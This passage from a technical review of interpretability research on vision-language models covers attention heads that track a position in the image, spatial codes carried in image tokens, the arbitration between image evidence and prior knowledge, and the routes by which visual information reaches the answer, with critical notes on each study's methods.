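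The model could represent that progress as a count, a set of finished panels or a position in the image. Gandikota and colleagues designed a case in which each would lead to a different answer. The source run had listed letters from panels 2 and 4. The target run had listed nothing, and the shape it had to find appeared in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the model's state at the last comma in the source run into its state at the colon in the target run.

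If the comma held a count of two, the model would skip two matches and answer from panel 3. If it held a set containing panels 2 and 4, panel 1 would be the first unfinished match. If it held a position, "done up to panel 4", the model would go to panel 6. In layers 13 to 18, the comma behaved like a count in 77.8% to 90.8% of cases. By layer 20 it held a position, and the model went to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues call this position the cursor.

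The binding heads set the cursor by matching the last written letter to its panel. When these heads were given keys from an image with that letter one panel further right, the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. The same change to random heads never caused a skip. When attention from the comma to the last letter was blocked, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases. The cursor marks a panel rather than a letter. When the next matching panel contained the letter just written, the model correctly repeated it in 95.8% of lists.

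The model usually selects the nearest unlisted match to the right of the cursor, and it goes back when none remains. An instruction to list from right to left reverses this order, and 16 attention heads in layers 18 to 23 attend to that instruction. Blocking these heads from attending to the instruction restored the usual order in 98.4% of lists.

The model chooses the next panel in layers 20 to 25, but three searches found no small group of heads that makes this choice. Most errors arise at this step. On longer strips, with seven matches among ten panels, the model wrote 75.8% of lists without a mistake, and its most common mistake was to skip a match. At these skips, the binding heads always attended most to the panel of the last written letter, correctly marking the model's place in the list. But the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of cases, compared with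 95.6% for correct answers.

### Where an edit should act

A researcher who wants the letter from panel 4 can change the location that the binding heads produce, or force the gaze heads to read panel 4 regardless of that location. The gaze heads act later, so the panel they read determines the answer if the two conflict. An edit to the binding heads also has to happen while the model processes the question, and at the right tokens. When two extra sentences separated the shape's name from the end of the question, patching the binding heads at the name changed the answer in only 52.0% of cases. Patching them at the following question tokens as well raised this to 87.0%.

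List answers are harder to change by editing at the question, because the model searches the image again at each comma. Changing the set of matching panels at the shape's name altered the next letter in only 21.0% of cases. Redirecting the gaze heads at the comma works much better, except when they point to a panel already on the list. This exception depends on the model's record of what it has written. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked attention from the comma to the last letter, redirecting the gaze heads to that letter's panel made the model repeat the letter in 97.6% of cases. The block alone caused repetition in 67.8% of cases, so redirecting the gaze heads as well seems to make it more reliable.

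Choosing heads by their causal effect, meaning how much patching each one changes the answer, also works better than choosing them by attention. The gaze heads from the comic strips were at a disadvantage because they were ranked on a different task, so Gandikota and colleagues also ranked heads by their attention to the correct panel on the letter task itself. Patching the queries of the top 32 heads in this ranking moved the answer in 63.3% of cases, and patching the top 100 moved it in 65.3%, compared with 74.0% for the 32 heads chosen by causal effect. This comparison somewhat favours the causal ranking, because the search used the same kind of patch as the test. But the causally chosen heads also did better when the patch replaced image values, by 93.7% to 64.8%.

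The choice of causal test also affects which heads a search finds. A search that blocked one head at a time from attending to the image picked heads whose queries moved the answer in 0.0% of cases. Other routes through the model make up for any single blocked head, so the ranking was probably little better than noise.

Attention rankings have a larger limitation. They mostly find the heads that read the described region and miss most of the heads that select it. The top 100 heads in the comic-strip ranking include 23 of the 32 gaze heads, but only 3 of the 18 heads involved in binding, about what chance would give, and 4 of the 16 relay heads.

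### Position information outside the object

Binding heads can match a request to a place only if the image tokens carry information about place. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models distinguish objects using spatial codes that do not depend on what the objects are. They traced errors, such as giving one object the colour of another, to failures in this system.

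Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that most of the information in these codes comes from the image encoder. In their experiment, one image has a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right. The model is asked which colour is to the left of the green square, and the correct answer is red. A second image has the red and blue squares swapped. Cui and colleagues replaced the red square's token vectors in the first image with the red square's vectors from the second, and did the same for blue. Every colour stayed where it was, but the red and blue vectors now came from the opposite side of an image. If the model relies on position information inside those vectors, it should answer blue.

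In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. Swapping each square together with a strip of background four tokens wide changed it to blue, both on the encoder's output and in the language model's layers up to 24. The larger swap is a more drastic edit, but disruption alone would not consistently produce the colour from the other side. The background therefore contributes to the answer, but neither swap moved it alone, so these results don't show whether it would be enough by itself.

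Cui and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise left, middle and right from the tokens on the objects, then applied them to the rest of the image. The predictions formed strips through the background in line with each object. In Gemma 3, the strips were present before the encoder's first attention layer, because the encoder adds a position code to every patch and patches in the same column share part of it. In Qwen2-VL, the strips formed over the encoder's first ten layers. Some of the information in the background may therefore be just each patch's own coordinates, but the swaps show that the language model uses it.

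The language model can partly replace this information when it is missing. Cui and colleagues gave each square the vectors of a same-coloured square from the middle of an otherwise empty image, and took the background vectors from a blank image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the tokens on the squares then did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had built its own position code in those tokens. Pixtral-12B seems to depend mainly on such a code, and answered only 55% of these questions correctly even with the images intact.

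An object's content can spread beyond its outline too. Gandikota and colleagues removed the panels and scattered the shapes over a blank canvas. They then blocked all text tokens from attending to the box around one shape, in every layer, and the model still named the shape's letter in every case. When they blocked attention to every image token closer to that shape than to any other, the model named the letter in 84.2% of cases. Blocking attention to the region an object occupies may therefore not stop the model from reading it.

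However, the tokens on an object still matter most when the question is about that object. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced image tokens in COCO photographs with an average vector and asked models to name an object or draw a box around it. For InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the object's tokens lowered box-drawing accuracy from 72.6% to 11.3% and naming accuracy from 83.3% to 33.2%. Replacing a similar share of random tokens left box-drawing accuracy above 70% and naming accuracy above 83%. The choice of photographs contributed to this result, because the researchers kept only those in which the models no longer reported the object after an image-editing program had removed it. This excluded cases where the models could infer the object from the background.

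These findings are consistent if different tokens hold the information needed for different questions. In the street photograph, it is sensible to edit attention to the 28 bus tokens when the question is about the bus's colour. For the question "Is the bus to the left of the van?", editing attention to those tokens alone could miss much of the position information, which may be in the tokens for the road below the bus and the sky above it.

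### From strips to photographs

The strip experiments are good evidence for the order of the steps, but their success rates are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Patching the original binding heads' outputs still changed the answer in 96.7% of cases when the shapes and letters were drawn over COCO photographs. But the targets were clean outlines with one letter inside, as before.

In a harder test, the model was asked to list the animals, vehicles or other objects in unaltered photographs. It produced a usable list for about 64% of the images. In those lists, blocking attention from the comma to the name just written made the model repeat that object in 79.6% of cases, much as it repeated letters on the strips. The gaze heads attended more to the next object than to the previous one in 83.6% of cases. These tests block or record attention, but none transfers location information from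 one ordinary photograph to another, so they support the later steps better than the binding step.

The rule for choosing the next item did not carry over. The model named the larger of two objects first in 70.8% of pairs and the one on the left first in 53.1%, which is close to chance. Preventing all text tokens from attending to the next object's region left 70% of lists unchanged, probably because information about the object had spread to other tokens.

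To strengthen the position signal in photographs, Cui and colleagues added their classifiers' learned directions to every image token, then asked the model again about left and right or above and below. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. Those figures use the best strength for each question, chosen with knowledge of the right answer. When they fixed the strength in advance and used new errors, the method corrected 10 of 31 horizontal errors and 8 of 21 vertical ones, while random directions corrected 5 and 4.

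The edit can also damage correct answers. At one fixed strength, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's overall accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma 3 4B's only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because nearly a fifth of Gemma's correct answers became wrong. As described, the edit adds the same vector to every token, so it can't indicate which object is on the left. It may make an existing signal easier for the language model to use, but its effect is weak evidence that photographs store that signal in strips of background.

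More direct edits to position information also have smaller effects on photographs. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a photograph contained a named object. They shifted the model's internal state at the object's name in the question, moving it from the average for one quarter towards the average for another. When the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, the largest increase in answers naming the new quarter was 32.5 percentage points above the effect of a random shift, in Janus-Pro-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the increase peaked at 8.9 points. A prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object raised the peak to 40.3 points in Janus-Pro-7B and 11.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The use of photographs may not be the only reason for the smaller effects, because shifting a state along an average direction is cruder than copying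 one from a matched image.

The best place to edit also varied. In InternVL3-8B, on a second set of photographs, the shift had an effect of 11.2 points at the object's name and 45.5 points at the last prompt token, in a deeper layer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the effect at the object's name to less than one point in eight of the ten models. Anyone applying an edit that works on strips to photographs therefore has to retest the layer, the token and the wording of the prompt before expecting it to work.

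## Choosing between the image and prior knowledge

A model can attend to the right region and still not report what is there. If a photograph shows a blue banana, the image supports the answer "blue", but the model's training supports "yellow". An intervention here has to replace one definite answer with another, as in the experiments with letters.

### Completing a sentence against the picture

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind of conflict from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote the start of a sentence ("The wolf is howling at the"), a list of words that fit common knowledge, such as "moon", and a list of words that fit the picture, such as "sun". For each model they tested, the researchers chose the common-knowledge word to which it gave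 the highest probability without the picture, and the picture word to which it gave the highest probability with the picture. They dropped sentences for which the model gave the picture word a higher probability than the common-knowledge word even without the picture, which left 436 sentences for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma 3 12B.

Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Across all the sentences, LLaVA-NeXT still scored the knowledge word above the picture word in 27% of cases, and Gemma 3 did so in 24%. Ortu and colleagues call this share factual accuracy. The measure compares only those two words, so a model can count as choosing "moon" even when it would write a different word.

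To find the attention heads behind each choice, the researchers used the logit lens, which projects each head's output at the last prompt token onto the vocabulary. They then compared the scores of the word that matched prior knowledge and the word that matched the image. They kept the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the knowledge word, which did so in about 85% of cases, and the 20 that most consistently favoured the image word. Both groups are concentrated in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the knowledge-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

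### Changing the attention of 40 heads

The edit acts on both groups at the last prompt token, after the softmax:

$$a_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{image}} \ \text{(image-favouring heads)}, \qquad a_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,a_{\text{text}} \ \text{(knowledge-favouring heads)}$$

A positive $\lambda$ should move the model towards its prior knowledge and a negative one towards the image. Editing in one direction raised LLaVA-NeXT's factual accuracy from 27% to 74%, while editing in the other lowered it to 16%. Gemma 3's accuracy peaked at 83%, up from a baseline that the paper gives as 18% here and 24% elsewhere. The same edit on 100 random heads made little difference, although those heads may have come from any layer.

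The range of $\lambda$, from −3 to 3, makes the result harder to interpret. At $\lambda = 1$, the edit sets the image-favouring heads' image weights to zero. At $\lambda = 3$, if the edit runs as written, it multiplies their original image weights by −2. A head that gave the image 0.61 of its attention then has image weights that sum to −1.22, which no softmax could produce. That head subtracts the image's content from the residual stream, so if it had been raising the score of "sun", it now lowers it. The strongest settings therefore test the effect of reversing these heads' contribution from the image, as well as the effect of removing it.

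The edit also changes the written answer less than the 74% figure suggests. In LLaVA-NeXT at $\lambda = 3$, the knowledge word outranked the picture word more often, but its average rank in the whole vocabulary fell from 3 to 31. Captions written under the edit stayed coherent at a strength of 3, though their wording changed, and broke down into repeated fragments at 10. The experiment is good evidence that these heads affect the balance between the two words, but weaker evidence that the edit makes the model say "moon".

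Ortu and colleagues argue that the image-favouring heads matter specifically when the picture and the model's knowledge conflict. They set these heads' image attention to zero on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an image contains a named object. Accuracy stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma 3, but fell to 50% without the image. However, this was the milder edit, which used $\lambda = 1$ and changed only one of the two groups of heads. Other heads could also have supplied the same information, so the image-favouring heads may be active on ordinary questions without being necessary for them.

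The heads carried over fairly well to a second dataset, Visual-Counterfact, which contains recoloured objects such as blue strawberries. A new search on that dataset found 13 of the same 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3. It also found 10 of the same 20 knowledge-favouring heads in each model.

### Removing the patches behind the picture's answer

In a separate experiment, Ortu and colleagues removed parts of the image without changing the heads. They used the image-favouring heads' attention only to choose which parts to remove. For each of the 20 heads, they selected the image tokens whose attention weight was at least a set fraction of that head's highest weight. They then set the input vector of every selected token to zero.

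Removing the 10% to 30% of patches that received the most attention from the 20 heads moved LLaVA-NeXT sharply towards the knowledge word, and factual accuracy levelled off near 80%. Removing patches chosen by gradients had a smaller effect, and removing the same number of random patches had very little. The answer based on the image therefore depends on a limited part of it, which these heads' attention locates well. The result does not show that the 20 heads carried the information to the answer, because zeroing a token removes its content for every head, not only these 20.

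Factual accuracy levels off at 80%, so the model still favours the picture word in about a fifth of cases. Removing all the visual evidence should bring accuracy close to 100%, because the researchers kept only sentences for which the model prefers the knowledge word without the picture. The remaining patches may still contain information about the unusual scene, or a zeroed token may pick up information from its neighbours in later layers.

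The heads' attention maps did better here than most of the maps discussed earlier, probably because the researchers chose the heads for this task. On 20 pictures with an outline around the unexpected object, Gemma 3's image-favouring heads gave a patch inside the outline a median of 4.4 times as much attention as a background patch. The ratio was 1.7 for gradients and 0.9 for random heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, the ratios were much closer, at 2.05 for the heads and 1.88 for gradients.

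### Swapping the contents of image tokens

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, also studied Visual-Counterfact, but changed hidden states instead of attention. They ran each model on a normal picture, such as a yellow banana, and on a recoloured version, such as a blue banana. They copied the hidden states at one layer from the normal run into the recoloured run and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They patched nine of the ten models they studied, using 100 pictures for each.

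| Model | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| Janus-Pro | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| InternVL2-26B | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

In most models, the image tokens account for the whole effect, but Qwen2-VL-7B is an exception. Copying its text tokens alone changed nothing, but copying them along with the image tokens raised the flip rate from 57% to 82%. Some text tokens probably contained colour information by that layer, so "blue" could remain in either set of tokens unless the patch replaced both.

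Across the 900 patched runs, no answer moved from "yellow" to "blue", but the experiment could not have produced that change. The copied states always came from the normal picture, where both the banana's colour and the model's prior knowledge favour "yellow", so nothing in the patch could favour "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the result as evidence that the layer influences the answer in one direction only, but testing the other direction would require copying states from the run with the blue banana into the run with the yellow one.

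The answer may flip to "yellow" because the copied image tokens come from a yellow banana, rather than because the model relies on prior knowledge. Using a green banana as the donor would separate these explanations, since a model that reads the copied tokens should then answer "green". The experiment shows that image tokens carry the colour the model reports, but it gives little evidence of how the model weighs that colour against prior knowledge.

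The better evidence for the paper's title comes from classifiers that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained on the hidden states of the seven smaller models. The classifiers could detect the altered colour a tenth of the way through the network, with an AUC of at least 0.865. Their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to give the colour in the picture or the usual one. So when a model calls a blue banana yellow, information about the blue has usually still reached the language model. Such errors were in the minority, as the picture's colour had the higher final score in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

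Copying only the last token's state switched 0% to 1% of answers from "blue" to "yellow", and the paper concludes that this common method fails in vision-language models. A simpler explanation is that the state was copied too early. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, for example, it was copied at layer 12 of 32, and the last token could still get the banana's blue color from the image tokens in every later layer. In the experiments with shapes and letters, copying the last token's state also had no effect until layer 20.

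### Heads that an answer from knowledge needs

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found that patching the last token does work on Visual-Counterfact, mainly in the second half of the network. They kept the picture of the blue strawberry and changed the question, asking either what colour the strawberry is here or what colour a strawberry usually is. Their five models answered the first question correctly at least 86% of the time. They answered the second, where the right answer is "red", correctly between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture. All further tests used the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

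Copying a head's output at the last token from one question's run into the other's had an unusually large effect for 2.5% to 4.8% of heads. That widely quoted range includes both promoting heads, which moved the answer towards the source run's, and heads that pushed it away. Each model has 8 to 24 promoting heads, or 1.6% to 3.8% of all its heads.

Zeroing the promoting heads' outputs changed 68% to 96% of the knowledge answers to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the visual answers to the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge. They repeated the search on 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, 17 to 33 of which produced a conflict in each model. Zeroing the promoting heads then changed 38% to 59% of knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of visual answers. The difference was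 statistically significant in four of the five models.

The asymmetry depends partly on how they chose the heads. Comparing two questions about one picture tends to find heads that respond to the word "usually". In an appendix, they kept the question fixed and compared the recoloured picture with the original, which tends to find heads that read the colour. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they zeroed the promoting heads that each search found.

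| Model | Question search: knowledge answers | Question search: visual answers | Picture search: knowledge answers | Picture search: visual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

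With the picture search, the asymmetry reverses in the first three models. Visual answers are still harder to remove, since neither set of heads changes more than 40.6% of them. But in those three models, both visual answers and answers from prior knowledge depend on particular heads.

Zeroing a head's output removes its information from both text and image, so this does not test attention weights. When Lietzow and colleagues measured the weights, the selected heads in the Qwen and LLaVA models gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more attention for "here" than for "usually". In PaliGemma, average attention to the image hardly changed, although the heads mattered just as much. Those heads seem to pick up different content from the positions they already attend to. An edit that only shifts weight between image and text might therefore fail to reproduce the switch in PaliGemma.

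### Counting legs and wheels

Models usually follow the image when asked about colours, but they rely much more on prior knowledge when asked to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some part, and the other shows a different number, such as a parrot with four legs. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors, compared with the one third expected from random errors. They relied on prior knowledge most when parts were missing, giving the usual count for about 65% of pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

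Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model seems to recall the usual count after recognising the animal in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts being counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports a related pattern: when a text passage contradicts a model's knowledge, the model answers from its knowledge more often if the question shows a picture of the subject instead of naming it.

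*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between attributes in six models. Before any extra training, the models tended to answer from the image for colour and size, and from prior knowledge for count, weight, and time and place. A result about the colour of bananas may therefore not apply to questions about the number of legs.

Li and colleagues tested whether the altered leg count survives inside the model by training an image generator to redraw pictures from the language model's final-layer image tokens. They trained it only on real photographs, so it was unlikely to add extra legs on its own. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn animals and found the altered number in 93% to 98% of cases, for three models that almost never answered these questions correctly. The image tokens clearly contain the extra leg, but the generator could redraw five legs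 even if the model never counted them. The models may therefore fail at counting, as well as at choosing between a count and their prior knowledge.

Li and colleagues could partly control whether the model answered from the image or from prior knowledge by setting one learned component of the last token's state. They counted a success only if the model favoured the image's answer under one setting and the usual answer under the other. The average success rate was 37.7%, compared with 14.7% for written instructions to use or ignore the image and 5.9% for a random component. Counts and weights were the hardest to control, even after further training.

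Of these studies, only those by Alzahrani and colleagues and by Ortu and colleagues edit attention weights. The patch removals, token swaps and redrawn pictures concern what the image tokens contain, and the tests by Lietzow and colleagues concern what heads pass on. In the counting experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues first found that Qwen3-VL-8B's last token gave the counted parts 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They then added a bias of log 2 or log 3 to those parts' scores before the softmax, in the 5% to 10% of heads that attended most selectively to them. A bias of log 3 would, for example, raise the parts' share of a head's attention from 0.10 to 0.25. In some settings, they also blocked those heads from attending to the rest of the image.

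Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models with public weights, or about 18 pictures out of 554. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 5.8 points. Alzahrani and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound, because they tried 12 settings per model and reported the best one on the same pictures. They report no comparison with a random region, so some of the gain may not depend on where the attention went. Missing parts caused the most errors, and the edit can't direct a model to a missing part, such as a leg, because no image token shows it.

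The edit requires access to the model's internals and a hand-drawn box around the parts to be counted. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw required neither, and it raised average accuracy across all 16 models by 4.3 points.

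## When blocking attention to the image stops changing the answer

By the time a vision-language model generates its answer, the question tokens may already contain the image information required for the answer. Blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image at that point barely changes the answer, even if the answer depends entirely on what the image shows.

### What the question tokens absorb

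Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B, a model with 80 layers, to describe 80 photographs from COCO. They then blocked every token it generated from attending to the image, in all layers. The model could still name the main objects, because the tokens of the instruction "describe the image" had already taken in information from the image. Another language model compared the objects in the normal and edited descriptions, and the average F1 score was 0.4, where 1 means that the two lists match. The edit affected details most. For example, the model still reported a black cat in a sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste, and it described an officer's white cap as black.

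In a related test, the model answered yes/no questions about a picture using only the stored states of that instruction. Its average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 84.8% with the full image. It scored 73.5% on questions about the type of scene but 46.7% on colours, no better than guessing. The stored states of a general instruction therefore contain the gist of a picture but few of its details. Those of a question about a bus probably contain more about the bus, since the question's tokens can attend to the relevant patches.

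Kaduri and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, in which they blocked the instruction tokens from attending to the image but let the generated tokens attend to it. The F1 score fell to 0. The model replied that it could not describe images, or repeated "I'm sorry", so it seems to have responded as if there were no image. We can therefore learn little from the score about how much information the generated tokens could have taken directly from the image, and it doesn't prove that all of it passes through the instruction tokens.

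### Two routes to the last token

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes by which image information can reach the last prompt token, which produces the answer. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last token attends to the question tokens. The researchers asked models to name an object (recognition), say where one object is relative to another (relations), and say where an object is in the picture (localization). They used drawings of coloured shapes and natural images, mostly photographs.

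A knockout can't show which route a model normally uses. If blocking the direct route doesn't change the answer, the model may never use that route, or it may switch to the text route when the direct one is blocked. Salazar and colleagues therefore added activation patching, which leaves both routes open and gives them conflicting information.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog to the left of a cat. Flipping it horizontally puts the dog on the right. The researchers run the model on the original photograph but replace the question tokens' states in every layer with those from a run on the flipped one. The last token can now get "left" from the image tokens or "right" from the question tokens, and the answer shows which it relies on. The table gives the share of answers that followed the question tokens in three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

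| Task | Images | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Relations | Drawings | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Localization | Drawings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | Natural | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

The models use the direct route to name objects and the text route to judge relations. For localization, the route depends on whether the picture is a drawing or a photograph. A drawing contains a single shape, whereas a photograph usually contains several objects, so the model may first have to identify which one the question refers to.

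The horizontal flip is a good test for natural images because it changes which side an object is on but keeps the objects, clutter and lighting the same. The researchers kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. Before this filter, accuracy across the image sets ranged from 90.5% to 100% for Qwen3-VL-4B, 81.1% to 100% for InternVL3.5-4B and 73.0% to 100% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The test covers only left and right, which are easier than other positions. On one set of COCO photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B located 95.2% of objects correctly in the left-right test but only 55.6% when the answers also included top and bottom. The text route may be less dominant on the harder questions.

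To see when the information moves, Salazar and colleagues patched one layer at a time and measured how far the answer $\tilde{y}$ from the other image recovered its probability:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{other}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}$$

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 with the original photograph, 0.92 with the flipped one and 0.47 after the patch, $R$ is 0.5. For relations, patching the image tokens worked in the early layers and stopped working once the information had moved to the question tokens in the middle layers. For recognition, patching the image tokens kept working deep into the network, and patching the question tokens never worked. An edit to the image tokens in a late layer could therefore still change the name of an object, but not change "left" to "right".

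InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern with somewhat weaker effects. So did LLaVA-1.5-7B, except that it also used the text route to locate shapes in drawings.

The wording of the prompt can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, such as "circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question tokens changed the object that Qwen3-VL-4B named. Patching had no such effect with four paraphrases of the question that did not list answers.

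### Blocking each route

The same researchers then blocked either the last token or the question tokens from attending to the image, in every layer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and images | Blocked from the image | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | Last token | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Recognition, drawings | Question tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | −75.5 |
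| Localization, drawings | Last token | 0.0 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Localization, drawings | Question tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | −49.5 |
| Relations, COCO | Last token | +1.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Relations, COCO | Question tokens | −27.5 | −23.4 | −26.1 |
| Localization, COCO | Last token | +2.0 | +5.5 | +0.3 |
| Localization, COCO | Question tokens | −17.0 | −15.0 | −21.1 |

Blocking the last token's attention to the image has little effect, even for recognition, where patching had shown that Qwen3-VL relies on the direct route. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model switches to the text route when the direct one is blocked. To check that the question tokens contain enough information, they replaced the image with random noise and gave the question tokens their states from a run with the real image. Among questions it had previously answered correctly, Qwen3-VL-4B still chose the right answer for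 all those about drawings. For natural images, it did so for 81.9% of recognition questions, 94.9% of relation questions and 95.8% of localization questions. These percentages are based only on how the model ranked the permitted answers. When locating shapes in drawings, it would have written "center" in 399 of 400 cases, although it ranked the correct side above the other three.

The effect may also be missing because the last token was not the only one on the direct route. Chat prompts contain formatting tokens between the question and the answer, and the researchers neither blocked nor patched these. Information about the object could have moved from the image to the answer through them. Salazar and colleagues consider this possibility when they block the last token from attending to the question, but it applies here too.

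LLaVA's recognition result is the hardest to reconcile with the patching results, which suggest that it names objects by the direct route. Blocking its question tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. The block may have disrupted the model in some broader way, as with the apologies from InternVL2. So a large drop after a knockout does not prove that the information normally travels through the blocked connection.

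### When the prompt contains the candidate answers

Testa, Wong and colleagues found in *From Vision to Language* (September 2026) that visual information enters mainly while the model processes the candidate answers. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos, each with the instruction "Choose the correct description" and two descriptions in Italian. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The researchers blocked parts of the prompt from attending to the video in all layers, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two full sentences as its response. The table gives the flip rates for 1,600 pairs about space and 1,600 about causes.

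| Blocked from the video | Qwen, space | Qwen, causes | LLaVA, space | LLaVA, causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Option A | 17.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| Option B | 15.0% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| All of the user's text | 26.4% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| Response | 8.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Blocking all of the user's text from attending to the video lowered Qwen's accuracy on spatial pairs from 67% to about 55%, close to the 54% it scored without the video. The response tokens could still attend to the video, but this made up for almost none of the loss.

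In both studies, the words that identify what to look for seem to collect the visual information, wherever they are in the prompt. In the video prompt, those words are in the options, which name the girl, the carpet and the path, while "Choose the correct description" names nothing in the video. This would reconcile the result with the finding that question tokens carry the information, and would also explain why listing the possible answers moved recognition to the text route. Testa and colleagues found that nouns were consistently among the words most affected by the block. They did not compare regions of equal length, though, so part of the options' larger effect may come from blocking more tokens.

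A third set of pairs tested the order of events. Both models scored below chance on these pairs even with the video, partly because they were biased against certain wordings, so the flip rates for this set are hard to interpret.

### Which layers matter

Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking InternVL2-76B's attention to the image from layer 40 onwards hardly affected its descriptions. When they allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.81. That is about the highest score possible on this measure, because the judge does not list objects consistently.

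*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another method. The researchers replaced the keys, values and other outputs of all image tokens with averages in chosen layers, which removed the differences between patches. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still performed well when they did this in many of the early and late layers, but not when they did it in the middle layers, about 14 to 21.

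The critical layers also depend on the task. Osaka and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, by blocking attention to the image from a chosen layer upwards. When the model counted coloured shapes and gave only the number, blocking the question tokens' attention to the image reduced accuracy if the block started below about layer 44. On TallyQA, which asks for counts of objects in photographs, accuracy fell only if the block started below about layer 24.

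Blocking attention to the image from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, or from the written tokens, caused no observed loss at any layer in either task. The marker consists of formatting tokens like those that Salazar and colleagues left unblocked, so for these counts, at least, the model did not need those tokens to attend to the image.

### A yes/no question

Suppose we ask the model, "Is the bus red? Answer yes or no." The first token it generates is its answer, and it predicts that token from the last prompt position. Lan and colleagues therefore measure the model's preference at this position, without generating any text.

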